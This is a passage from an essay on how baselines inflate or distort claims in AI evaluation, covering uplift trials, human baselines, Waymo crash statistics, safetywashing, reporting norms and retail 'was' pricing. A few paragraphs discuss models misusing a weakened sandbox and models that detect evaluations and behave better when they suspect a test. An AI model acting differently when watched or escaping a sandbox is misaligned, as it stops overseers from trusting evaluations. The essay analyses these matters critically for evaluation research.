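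Changing the outcome measure can change the measured uplift even when the control stays the same. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also compared beginners who had language models with beginners who had only the internet, but on computer-based tasks. The group with models was 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. A developer could accurately cite these trials to support either a large or a small uplift. The computer result is more precise but further from the real danger than the laboratory result.

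### Baselines that nobody measured

Some safety reports replace the control group with an estimate. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran biology exercises in which teams used the model for up to 16 hours. Graders then estimated how long reproducing the teams' work would have taken without the model. The estimate was 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, according to the system-card passages that Mowshowitz quotes. At eight hours a day, 15 days is 120 hours, or 7.5 times the time allowed.

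The estimate may be reasonable, but its baseline is unspecified. Experts without Mythos 5.2 might still use Opus 5.5 or search the internet, and each assumption gives a different number of days. The participants' opinions have the same problem. In one scenario, 13 of 16 said they could not have completed the task in time without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in another.

People can be badly wrong about how they would do without AI. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 programming tasks done by 16 experienced developers. The developers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools date from early 2025, and newer ones may well help, but the gap between belief and measurement is a reason to be cautious about any estimated baseline.

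An unmeasured baseline also affects Anthropic's assessment of AI research. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5, it wrote that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz reports that METR later estimated an acceleration of about 1.9 times at Anthropic, and potentially up to 3 times. He therefore disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research.

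Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would work today without AI. Suppose its current pace is 190 on some scale. The acceleration is 1.9 times if its pace without AI would have been 100, and 2.1 times if it would have been 90. A 10% error in the baseline is therefore enough to move the result across a twofold threshold, and a high estimate of the pace without AI keeps the result below it.

### Which humans a model is compared with

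Developers and safety researchers use human scores as baselines, often to claim that a model performs at or above human level. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov et al., 2025) reviews 115 human baselines from studies of AI models. It finds that the usual methods are not rigorous enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably, and that researchers document them too poorly for readers to judge them. The paper also offers a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, based on research on measurement and AI evaluation.

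When a report compares a model with humans, the choice of people can affect the result more than the choice of model. The paper that introduced MMLU, the 57-subject exam discussed above, reported a score of 34.5% for online crowd workers without special training and estimated expert-level accuracy at 89.8%. The researchers based the expert estimate on the 95th percentile of real test-takers where such data existed and made educated guesses for other subjects.

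Google used that estimate when it described Gemini Ultra as the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. The model led by 0.2 points, but only with a special voting method that raised its score to 90.0%. With five worked examples in the prompt instead, it would have fallen about six points short. Both scores were well above the other human baseline.

Selecting questions can also distort a human baseline. GPQA, the science benchmark that Epoch AI used to check developers' scores, has a "Diamond" subset made up of questions that experts had answered correctly and most skilled non-experts had got wrong. Choosing questions this way makes the original experts' score too high and the non-experts' too low, for the same reason that choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. The original experts scored about 81% on the subset, while experts later recruited by OpenAI scored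 about 70%. A model that scored 75% would be below the first expert baseline but above the second.

A low human score makes a model look more dangerous, so researchers who want to warn about AI risk benefit from a weak human baseline, while developers who want to reassure regulators benefit from a strong one. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), expert virologists averaged 22.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The experts had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities, which addresses some of the obvious objections to this baseline. But the uplift trials show that answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

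### Waymo and the average driver

Fortune, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026), reported Waymo's finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. That figure depends on which human drivers count as comparable, and building that baseline takes a lot of work.

The first adjustment is for road type. Freeways have fewer injury crashes per mile than city streets, and Waymo's cars have driven mainly on city streets. Suppose people have three injury crashes per million miles on streets and one on freeways, and drive equal distances on each, for an average of two. A robotaxi that stays on streets and has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles is 80% safer than people on the same streets, but 70% safer than people overall. Excluding freeways from the human figure is fair as long as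 the cars stay off them too.

Location also matters, because robotaxis spend more time in busy districts than the average driver does. In *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024), Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, mostly from Waymo, adjusted human crash rates to match where Waymo's cars drove. The adjustment raised the human rate by 10% to 47% in San Francisco, depending on crash severity. In Los Angeles, the effect ranged from a 7% reduction to a 34% increase.

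The third adjustment accounts for unreported crashes. Waymo has to report even minor crashes to the federal government, whereas drivers often settle them privately. US government researchers estimate that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo's published method therefore divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

Without these corrections, the headline reduction would be smaller but still large. An 82% reduction means that Waymo's rate is 18% of the human baseline. Without the correction for unreported crashes, it would be 18/0.68, or about 26%, of the human rate, which is a 74% reduction. Removing San Francisco's largest location adjustment as well would leave a reduction of about 61%. This calculation is deliberately harsh, since there are good reasons for both corrections and most locations needed smaller location adjustments.

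Critics such as Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety engineer, object to using the average driver as a baseline. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, as well as many old cars without modern safety features. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober professional driver in a new car needs a stronger baseline.

A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses the point about old cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general human baseline, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent vehicles with driver-assistance features. Using liability claims also avoids the problem of crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Waymo employees helped write the study, so it has the same conflict of interest as Waymo's other research.

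The objection about inattentive drivers has a larger effect. Waymo built a computer model of a driver who is always sober and watching the road, and compared it with its own system in simulations of fatal crashes. The model driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's system avoided 75%. Waymo's system had a third fewer collisions than the model driver, a much smaller gain than 82%. The simulations covered only a few crashes and a different mix of situations, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that much of the advantage comes from never being drunk or distracted.

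Waymo can reply that real roads are full of imperfect drivers. If its cars replace a typical mix of trips, the average driver is the right baseline for estimating how many injuries they prevent, while the attentive driver is the right baseline for judging how well the software drives. Neither comparison shows whether the cars reduce deaths. Human drivers in the United States have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so even 270 million miles would normally produce only about three, too few to measure a difference with much confidence.

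### Safety scores that rise with capability

Safety benchmarks have another baseline problem, because some scores improve whenever models get more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Safetywashing*. They combined many models' scores on standard capability benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, using the weighting that captured the most variation between models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

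Scores on many of the safety benchmarks, including popular tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, correlated strongly with general capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, do no new safety work and still report better safety results. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Other benchmarks correlated weakly or negatively with capability. For example, more capable models knew more about hazardous subjects, so they did worse on a test where such knowledge lowers the safety score.

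Two ways of scoring a model's confidence show how the problem arises. A model is well calibrated if it is right 60% of the time when it reports 60% confidence. The Brier score, which is better when lower, averages the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong). If a perfectly calibrated model has the same confidence *p* in every answer, its expected Brier score is

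p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

A model that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer has a Brier score of 0.24. A model with 90% accuracy and 90% confidence scores 0.09, and lower is better. The improvement comes entirely from accuracy, because calibration error, which compares stated confidence with actual accuracy, is zero for both. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, where the Brier score was closely correlated with capability but calibration error was not.

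A fairer baseline is the safety score that a model of the same capability would normally get. Suppose that earlier models fit the line

expected safety score = 20 + 0.8 × capability score

Suppose that, based on their capability scores, an old model with a score of 60 is expected to score 68 on safety, and a new model with a score of 75 is expected to score 80. If the old model scores 68 on safety and the new one scores 79, the developer can report an 11-point safety improvement, even though the new model is one point below what its capability predicts.

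This correction can discount real safety gains. Some capability gains make a model safer, such as when it stops giving wrong medical advice because it knows more medicine, and its users benefit regardless of the cause. Developers may also put more safety work into their strongest models, so part of the correlation may reflect that work. The line also depends on which models the researcher includes. The adjusted score is best for judging whether a safety method worked, and the raw score is best for judging how the model behaves.

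The sandbox results above don't fit the simplest version of safetywashing. O'Rahilly and Kaviani point out that more capable models are better at finding ways out of a sandbox, so capability alone could have increased misuse by the newer Claude models. Misuse fell instead, which suggests that something besides capability changed.

Stronger models may also be better at recognising tests and may behave well because of it, an effect that is harder to exclude. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure this by examining models' internal states during behavioural audits. The model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate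 of how this awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

Suppose two models each misbehave in 5% of cases when they don't suspect a test and never when they do. If the first suspects a test 32% of the time during evaluation and the second 43%, their measured misbehavior rates would be 3.4% and 2.9%. The second would look about a sixth safer, although the two would behave identically in real use.

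An effect of that size could easily account for the difference between Mythos 5.2's 3.1% and Opus 5.5's 3.3% in the sandbox evaluation, but the fall from Mythos 5's 39% is harder to explain this way. If Mythos 5.2 misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 whenever it didn't suspect a test, it would have to suspect one, and behave perfectly as a result, in about 92% of scenarios. That is more than twice the share in the audits, although a weakened sandbox with a useful password just outside may arouse more suspicion than most audits do. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by making the scenarios more realistic, or by suppressing the model's awareness of the test and measuring how its behaviour changes.

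Similarly, if developers test protective software only against weak, fixed attacks, it will look more effective than it is against attackers who adapt.

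## How well existing reporting norms have worked

Conferences, developers, outside testers and lawmakers have set rules for reporting AI results, but few of them mention baselines. The best evidence that the rules change behaviour is for details that take one sentence to add, such as the hardware used in an experiment.

| Norm | Requirement on baselines | Who checks | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
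| NeurIPS checklist | Code for baselines, if authors release code | Reviewers | Hardware reporting grew faster; effect on baselines unstudied |
| Checklist for language research | Runtime and size of each model | Reviewers | More tuning details, by authors' own account |
| Conference code audits | Code that matches the reported results | AI agents and reviewers | Authors fixed or explained errors |
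| Model cards | None | Nobody outside the developer | Wide use; effect on comparisons unstudied |
| Evaluation reporting schemes | Very little | Database maintainers, in one case | Unstudied |
| Shared leaderboards | The same test for every model | Organisers | Possibly fewer outdated baselines, but some gaming |
| EU code of practice | A safe reference model, for some safety claims | EU AI Office | Unstudied |
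| California and New York AI laws | None | State officials | Unstudied |
| Advertising law | Evidence for the claim | Regulators, rivals and courts | Orders against single companies; wider effect unstudied |

### What conferences ask authors

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, makes authors attach a checklist to every paper and rejects papers that lack one. Authors answer yes, no or n/a to each question. Three questions in the 2026 version bear on the problems in earlier sections:

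- On tuning, authors say whether they specified "all the training details (e.g., data splits, hyperparameters, how they were chosen)". Hyperparameters are the settings that researchers tune.
- On noise, they say whether they report "error bars suitably and correctly defined" or other information about statistical significance.
- On compute, they say whether they give "sufficient information on the computer resources" for each experiment. They should also disclose whether the whole project used more computation than the reported experiments did, for example on failed runs.

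All three questions check what researchers disclose, not whether the comparison was fair. A researcher who ran 100 tuning trials for a new method and one for its rival could truthfully answer yes to all three by describing both searches. That disclosure would still help, because readers could see the two numbers and discount the gain. But the tuning question doesn't mention the rival, so authors can easily read it as covering only their own method.

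The checklist mentions baselines once, in a note to the question about releasing code, which says that the main results "include your new method and baselines". Authors may answer no if their code is proprietary, and answering no is generally not grounds for rejection. The wording on tuning and code was nearly the same four years earlier (NeurIPS, 2022).

In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) asks whether a paper supports its claims and whether it handles a difficult task better than previous work, but doesn't say how to choose that work. The guidelines call for comparison with both machine-learning baselines and common methods from outside the field only when a paper is "use-inspired", meaning that it addresses a specific real-world need. Even that rule would not have caught the usual fault in the fluid-equation papers, which included a standard solver but ran it at needlessly high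 accuracy.

In 2020, natural language processing (NLP) conferences introduced a more detailed checklist, which Dodge and colleagues had proposed alongside their formula for the expected best score. As Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) explain in *Reproducibility in NLP*, authors state on the checklist whether they report the range searched for each setting, the number of search trials, how the final settings were chosen and the average runtime of each approach. With those details for both the new method and the baseline, a reader could estimate how much of a gain came from unequal tuning. But authors could say the information was missing and still submit the paper.

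### How carefully authors answer

NeurIPS first required a checklist during review in 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2020) reports that 89% of submissions claimed to describe how the experiments were run, while 36% marked error bars as not applicable. These percentages add up to 125%, so at least 25% of submissions did both.

Some checklist answers may also have been wrong. About 40% of submissions claimed to include code, but reviewers confirmed it for only 71.5% of those. Reviewers may have overlooked some code, so fewer than 28.5% of these claims may have been false. Only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers helped them evaluate a paper.

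Magnusson and colleagues examined 10,405 checklists from four NLP conferences in 2020 and 2021. Papers with more yes answers had a higher acceptance rate, but papers with only yes answers were accepted less often than this trend would predict. The researchers suspect that some of those authors ticked yes throughout just to get through the form. At two of the conferences, 77% of reviewers found the answers somewhat or very useful. This was a more positive response than at NeurIPS, though the two surveys offered different response options.

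Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing checklist answers to make authors more accountable. The NLP conference EMNLP did so in 2025, and *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined the checklists of 3,214 papers. About 6% of the checklists contradicted themselves. In the main conference track, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or no longer than ten words. Word count is a crude measure, since "we trained no models" is a good reason for not reporting training settings. The study didn't compare published checklists with unpublished ones, so it can't show whether publication made authors more careful.

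The questions about experiments did relatively well in that study, with high rates of yes answers and the fewest poor explanations. One is whether a reported result comes from a single run or is an average or a maximum. An honest answer would show when researchers had reported the best of several runs, at least for the new method.

### Whether checklists changed the papers

Two studies looked for changes in the papers themselves, and they seem to disagree. Magnusson and colleagues compared accepted papers from after the NLP checklist was introduced with a hand-checked sample of 50 papers from 2018, before it existed. The later papers reported more on eight of ten items, including items on tuning and summary statistics. However, the later figures are the authors' own answers. If authors overstated these items as much as NeurIPS authors seem to have overstated code, part of the rise is not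 real. Reporting then levelled off, with average differences between the four conferences of at most 2.2 percentage points.

In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used a language model instead of self-reports to check for seven kinds of information in 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Documentation improved a great deal over the decade, and the share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% to 69%. But the improvement began before the conferences introduced their checklists. Of the 35 trends studied (seven kinds of information at each of five conferences), only 15 rose faster after the conference introduced its checklist or guideline, compared with about 17 or 18 expected by chance.

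The result looks better at NeurIPS, which introduced its checklist first. The table gives the average yearly change, in percentage points, in the share of papers that included each kind of information.

| Information | NeurIPS, 2014–2018 | NeurIPS, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | +0.8 | +11.7 |
| Experiment setup, including settings | −0.8 | +3.1 |
| Division of data into training and test sets | +0.3 | +2.1 |
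| Software versions | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| Pseudocode | −0.9 | +0.6 |
| Open code | +5.0 | +4.9 |
| Open datasets | +2.8 | +1.6 |

Five of the seven trends improved at NeurIPS, compared with ten of 28 at the other four conferences. Five or more of seven would improve by chance about 23% of the time, so the count is weak evidence on its own. The jump in hardware reporting is much harder to attribute to chance. Hardware reporting also rose at the other four conferences, but by less. Hardware is also among the easiest things to report, since authors know what they used and gain nothing by hiding it.

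Coakley and colleagues found no evidence of a general effect, but this doesn't show that checklists don't work, because their test may have missed some real effects. A checklist that caused a single jump in its first year could leave the later slope unchanged or even flatter. The use of open datasets had little room left to grow, since 91% of experimental papers used them by 2024. ICML had only two years of data after its checklist began, and ICLR had introduced only an optional statement.

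Neither study measured whether baselines became stronger or better tuned. The seven kinds of information in the larger study also leave out error bars. There appears to be no before-and-after study of whether any checklist made comparisons fairer. Researchers could do one by taking papers published before and after a checklist was introduced, counting the tuning trials for each method, and comparing the reported baselines with the best earlier scores.

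### Audits that run the code

A checklist can't show whether its answers are true. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because someone who invented their results could fill it in as easily as anyone else. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes an AI assistant for authors that NeurIPS tried out in 2024. The assistant compared checklist answers with the text of the paper but ran no code. In an adversarial test, authors could get a better assessment by rewriting their explanations without changing the paper.

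Some conferences have started to run the code behind papers. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit of all 36 papers in its study of the STAI-X 2026 conference. For each figure or table of results, authors listed the command that produces it, the expected output and any reason others might be unable to reproduce it. An AI agent then tried to run the code. Human reviewers decided which problems to raise, and an unresolved problem kept a paper out of the proceedings.

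The agent's first check succeeded for 48 of the 133 results. Most of the 85 failures didn't lead to a request, because authors can't reasonably fix limits such as private data or a very long running time. The reviewers raised 20 issues across ten papers, including missing code, crashes and differences between the code and the paper. Authors responded with corrections, extra material or explanations, and the reviewers closed all 20 issues, although some results remained only partly verified.

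This is more direct evidence of changed behaviour than any of the checklist studies provide, because authors corrected their materials in response to specific requests. But it comes from one small conference, and the authors knew that publication depended on the outcome. The study did not test whether the threat of an audit makes researchers more careful beforehand.

An audit of this kind can detect when the submitted code contains a different version of the rival method from the one in the paper, but not when a weak baseline runs as described. If a rival scored 70 with poor settings and could have scored 75 with good ones, re-running the code will produce 70 again.

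Auditors can also make unfair comparisons. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers of a similar project at ICML 2026 said a paper's result was wrong, then withdrew the claim after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

### Model cards and their successors

Developers of commercial models mostly publish outside conferences, so their main reporting norm is the model card. The original outline for model cards leaves out competing models, and nobody outside the company has to approve what a developer includes. Developers have widely adopted the name, but there seems to be no study of whether model cards made developers' comparisons fairer.

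Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues argue in *EvalCards* (2025) that the original format no longer suits general-purpose models because it does not tie each ability to a benchmark, a scoring rule and a prompting method. They propose a short form that does. When they filled it in for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, they had to mark the scoring rule as "N.A." for six of the 11 benchmarks.

The EvalCards form would have helped with some of the prompting disputes described earlier. It has separate columns for scores with and without worked examples in the prompt, so a reader would see that two models' scores came from different methods. But each form covers only one model and has no field for a comparison model or the source of its score. EvalCards is also only a proposal, and Dhar and colleagues kept it light so that developers would be willing to use it.

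A project with a similar name has gone further. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public database that combines scores from leaderboards, testing software and developers' reports. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. For each result, the project's software flags missing test settings, thin documentation and conflicts with other published scores.

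Reuel and colleagues identified the minimal settings someone would need to re-run a test. For most benchmarks, these are the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agents, they also include the harness, the test plan and the limits on the agent's work. At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule. Among 180 model-benchmark pairs with scores from both the developer and an outsider, developers' entries included an average of 0.0% of these settings, and outsiders' entries included 16.6%.

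The figure of zero probably overstates how secretive developers are. The database builds its records from automatic converters, copies of leaderboards and community contributions, so a setting disclosed in a footnote of a long system card may never reach it. Developers do sometimes disclose such conditions on launch pages, as Google and OpenAI did in the cases above. It is safer to read the finding as showing that readers can look up very little of this information in one place.

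The benchmarks themselves also had little documentation. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information in the project's 28-field form, which includes fields for what the test measures and its known limits.

The findings on comparability matter most for baselines. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a score. That party was usually not the developer, since the share of pairs with only a developer's score peaked at 15.1%, for agent benchmarks. Still, someone who quotes a rival's score will usually have no other score to check it against. In 94 of the 181 groups where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. A difference that large lets a developer who wants a low baseline choose a lower score. However, the threshold ignores sampling error, so some of these differences on small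 benchmarks are just noise.

Reuel and colleagues' wider framework includes baselines among the things to settle before a test begins, but the database covers only published material. It also gives no grades and sets no pass mark, because the researchers want to make omissions visible and leave the judgement to readers. This could put pressure on developers, particularly if buyers start to consult the database, but nobody has yet shown that it has changed what developers report. Repeating the same measurements each year would be an easy way to find out.

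### Leaderboards and outside testers

A shared leaderboard removes several choices that inflate a reported gain, because one organiser tests every model in the same way and each new entrant appears next to the current leader. Ritzert found that outdated baselines were less common on a maintained graph leaderboard, which is consistent with this.

Developers adapt to leaderboards such as LMArena, a website that ranks models by public vote. Visitors type a prompt and pick the better of two answers from unnamed models. In April 2025, Meta launched its Llama 4 Maverick model with an LMArena score of 1417, which put it in second place. Meta had obtained that score with an experimental version that it tuned for conversation and did not release. The released version ranked about 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said that Meta had not followed its policy as it expected, and tightened the rules.

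Meta had disclosed that the version it tested was experimental, but customers who compared its score with those of rival models were judging a version that nobody could download. The shared test fixed the baseline for all developers but still let them choose which version of a new model to submit.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, published the same month, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on LMArena before the launch. A developer could use such testing to publish only its best score. If the 27 versions had been equally good, chance alone would be expected to put the highest score about two standard deviations above the average. LMArena disputed several of the paper's conclusions and defended private testing as a way for developers to find the version that people prefer. Picking the best-scoring version selects for both quality and luck, so private testing can help find a better version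 and still inflate its score. Scoring the chosen version only on votes collected after release would remove that inflation.

Outside testers such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis make this kind of selection harder by running the released model themselves. Epoch AI checked eight developers' scores on a science benchmark and found no significant exaggeration. This could be because the risk of exposure kept developers honest, or because they would have been honest anyway. Telling which explanation is right would require scores from before outside testing became common, or from benchmarks that outsiders can't run.

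The testers cannot make a developer use their numbers. But OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra included Artificial Analysis's index, so readers could at least find evidence against the headline claim on the same page.

### AI disclosure laws

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to regulating a baseline. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter lets a developer reduce testing, including testing by outside evaluators, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

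The code sets conditions on that comparison. The reference model must normally have undergone a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the developer must know enough about how it was built and protected. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must not exceed the reference model's by more than a negligible margin. The developer must also have no reason to expect the new model to pose materially different dangers.

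These conditions address the problem of chained comparisons described in the previous section. A release that was 25% more capable than the last would fail the benchmark test. A model that passed by comparison would not have had a full assessment of its own, so it could not normally serve as the next reference. Their weak point is the benchmark score, because a developer who wants the exemption benefits from a low one. The code therefore also calls for strong efforts to bring out a model's abilities during testing. The EU's AI Office receives the developers' reports, but no public study seems to have examined how developers choose reference models.

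The exemption applies only to serious risks. The code does not specify which rival model a developer should include in a launch table or how to test it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also focuses on catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A safety report that made a model look harmless by comparing it with a badly chosen baseline might break that rule, but a misleading claim about coding scores would not.

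New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's approach of requiring safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Neither law requires a developer to compare a model with anything, or to state the conditions under which it tested a rival. It is too early to judge either law's effect on reporting, and no study seems to have tried.

### Advertising law

Advertising law is older and covers ordinary performance claims. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their decisions. Advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

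The FTC applied this rule to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose text, because the underlying model had been built to classify academic writing. In an order finalized in August 2025, the FTC barred the company from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence, and required it to keep that evidence and notify customers.

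Workado advertised a single score, not an improvement. It presented the score as applying to general use when it held, at best, only under favourable conditions, a fault that also inflates comparisons. Another FTC case involved a baseline. DoNotPay had marketed its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", and the FTC alleged that the company never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The final order, from February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000.

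A typical launch table would be harder to challenge than either claim. The scores are usually accurate, the test conditions are often in a footnote, and many of the readers are professionals, who may be harder to mislead than ordinary consumers. Accurate numbers can still be deceptive if they leave a false overall impression, and a footnote doesn't always fix that. But US law also tolerates vague, unmeasurable boasts, and "the world's most intelligent" model might well count as one. "Scores 21.7 points higher than GPT-5.5" is a factual claim rather than a boast, but it would be true.

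US law also allows a company to sue a rival over false or misleading comparisons, and AI developers have the expertise to spot an unfair test and the money to pursue a case. In the European Union, an advertisement that identifies a competitor must objectively compare features that are "material, relevant, verifiable and representative". A score from an internal benchmark that no outsider can run would be hard to call verifiable.

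No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a weak baseline in an AI launch table under any of these laws. Developers may be reluctant to bring such a case because their own tables would face the same scrutiny. The FTC's orders changed what two companies could say about their products, but no one has studied whether the orders made other AI companies more careful.

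## How retail law regulates "was" prices, and what the rules achieved

A discount from a "was" price works much like an AI improvement claim, and retail regulators have dealt with such discounts since at least the 1950s. Suppose a shop normally charges €100 for a pair of headphones. It raises the price to €140 for one day, then sells them for €105 under a sign that reads "25% off". The sign is arithmetically correct, because €105 is 25% less than €140, but shoppers are paying 5% more than the normal price.

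The advertised saving of €35 can be split like a reported gain in a benchmark score. The saving is −€5 against the usual price, and the other €40 comes from the raised baseline. The shop did charge €140, so a law against false numbers might not cover the claim. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which earlier prices a shop may use as a reference price. US regulators judge whether the former price was genuine, while EU law sets the reference price by a formula.

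### The US test of a genuine price

The FTC first issued its Guides Against Deceptive Pricing in 1958, and they took their current form in 1967. They allow a shop to advertise a reduction from its own former price if it offered the item at that price "on a regular basis for a reasonably substantial period of time". In the guides' example of a false bargain, a retailer who normally sells pens for $7.50 raises the price to $10 for a few days, expecting to sell hardly any, then cuts it back and advertises pens that "Were $10".

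The retailer doesn't need to have sold anything at the former price, provided it offered the item at that price openly, recently and in good faith. If the advertisement says "formerly sold at", the retailer must have made substantial sales at that price.

The guides also cover comparisons with other sellers. If several of the main shops in an area charge $10 for a pen, a retailer can advertise "Price Elsewhere $10, Our Price $7.50". If only a few small suburban shops charge $15 and the large ones charge about $7.50, the retailer can't claim a "Retail Value" of $15, because that would mislead shoppers about what the pen usually costs. Similarly, retailers may compare their prices with a manufacturer's list price only if shops in the area make substantial sales at that price.

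None of these tests specifies a number of days or sales. This lets the FTC account for how different goods sell, but leaves honest retailers unsure where the limit is.

The FTC stopped applying the guides soon after it finished them. Friedman (2016), in *Reconsidering Fictitious Pricing*, describes frequent cases until 1969, when critics accused the agency of wasting its resources on trivial matters. The FTC issued its last order dealing only with fictitious pricing on December 31, 1970. Robert Pitofsky, who later chaired the FTC, explained in 1977 that the agency had wanted to encourage discount stores because they increased price competition. The guides remain in place, but Friedman found no federal enforcement in the decades that followed.

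Private lawsuits have been a poor substitute for government enforcement, because shoppers struggle to prove that a fake discount cost them money. In 2010, a federal appeals court found no financial harm to a customer who had paid the price she agreed to. In 2013, another appeals court let a case against the department store Kohl's proceed after the customer said he would not have bought the goods without the false discount. The FTC declined a 2014 request from four members of Congress to investigate outlet stores, saying it had received too few complaints, though shoppers who believe a fake discount have no reason to complain.

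### Competition and inflated reference prices

The FTC also expected competition to drive out fake discounts. Staelin, Urbany and Ngwe (2023), in *Competition and the Regulation of Fictitious Pricing*, argue that competition encouraged them instead. They say the FTC assumed that shoppers mostly ignore the "was" price and compare the prices they would actually pay, and that competition rewards honest sellers because watchful shoppers punish dishonest ones.

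Marketing research contradicts the first assumption. Showing a high regular price next to a sale price makes people willing to pay more, and it can also stop them looking for a better offer. Because shoppers respond this way, the second assumption fails too. Suppose two shops sell the same sofa for $599, and one of them adds "was $1,399". Some shoppers will choose that shop, and the honest one can win them back by lowering its price or adding a "was" price of its own. Adding the claim is cheaper because it costs almost nothing, while a lower price reduces the revenue from every sale. More competitors increase the pressure on each shop to do one or the other.

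Friedman describes a toaster oven that Macy's sold for $252, about 40% off a "regular" price of $417. Amazon and Best Buy had charged $250 for several months without advertising a discount. Macy's said it did not claim to have sold any at $417. A shopper who took the 40% discount for a bargain paid only $2 too much, but an honest competitor lost the sale.

There is less evidence on how far fake discounting has spread. Among 31 retailers, the number of discount offers rose by 63% between 2009 and 2012, and the average discount grew from 25% to 36%, but these figures include genuine discounts. Fake discounts probably became more common after the FTC stopped enforcing its guides. That doesn't prove that the end of enforcement caused the increase, because retail changed in many other ways over those decades.

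Staelin and colleagues propose adding a third price to the label, the "true normal price". *The Power of Revealing True Prices*, a summary of their research, defines it as the price the shop charged most often over the past three months. If a shop offered the sofa at $1,399 for two weeks and at $599 for ten, the label would show a regular price of $1,399, a sale price of $599 and a true normal price of $599.

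In an experiment with 900 people whose pay depended on their choices, adding a high regular price to a sale price made people significantly more likely to buy. The effect disappeared when the label also showed the true normal price.

European research is a reason to be cautious about relying on disclosure. According to UOKiK's *Is the discount obvious to everyone?* (2026), a press release from Poland's consumer authority, most participants in a European Commission study believed the percentage discounts they saw. They failed to spot a misleading one even when the product page gave both the correct previous price and the higher price used to calculate the percentage. The two results may be compatible, because people can respond to a plain label without recognising a trick. But they suggest the wording and position of the extra price matter a great deal.

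Shops could also manipulate the true normal price, because it depends on how long they offered a price, not how many people paid it. A shop that asked $1,399 for the sofa for seven weeks out of twelve would have a true normal price of $1,399, even if nobody bought it until the price fell. This would cost the shop much more than raising the price for a day, since it would lose most of its sales for seven weeks.

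### The lowest price of the past 30 days

The European Union sets the "was" price by formula. Article 6a of its Price Indication Directive requires a shop that announces a price reduction to state the lowest price it charged during at least the previous 30 days. In the headphones example, that price is €100. The shop can still sell the headphones for €105, but it can't advertise this as a reduction.

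The rule stops a shop from choosing which of its recent prices to compare against. A shop could still charge €140 for more than a month and then advertise €105 as 25% off, but it would first have to accept a month of poor sales.

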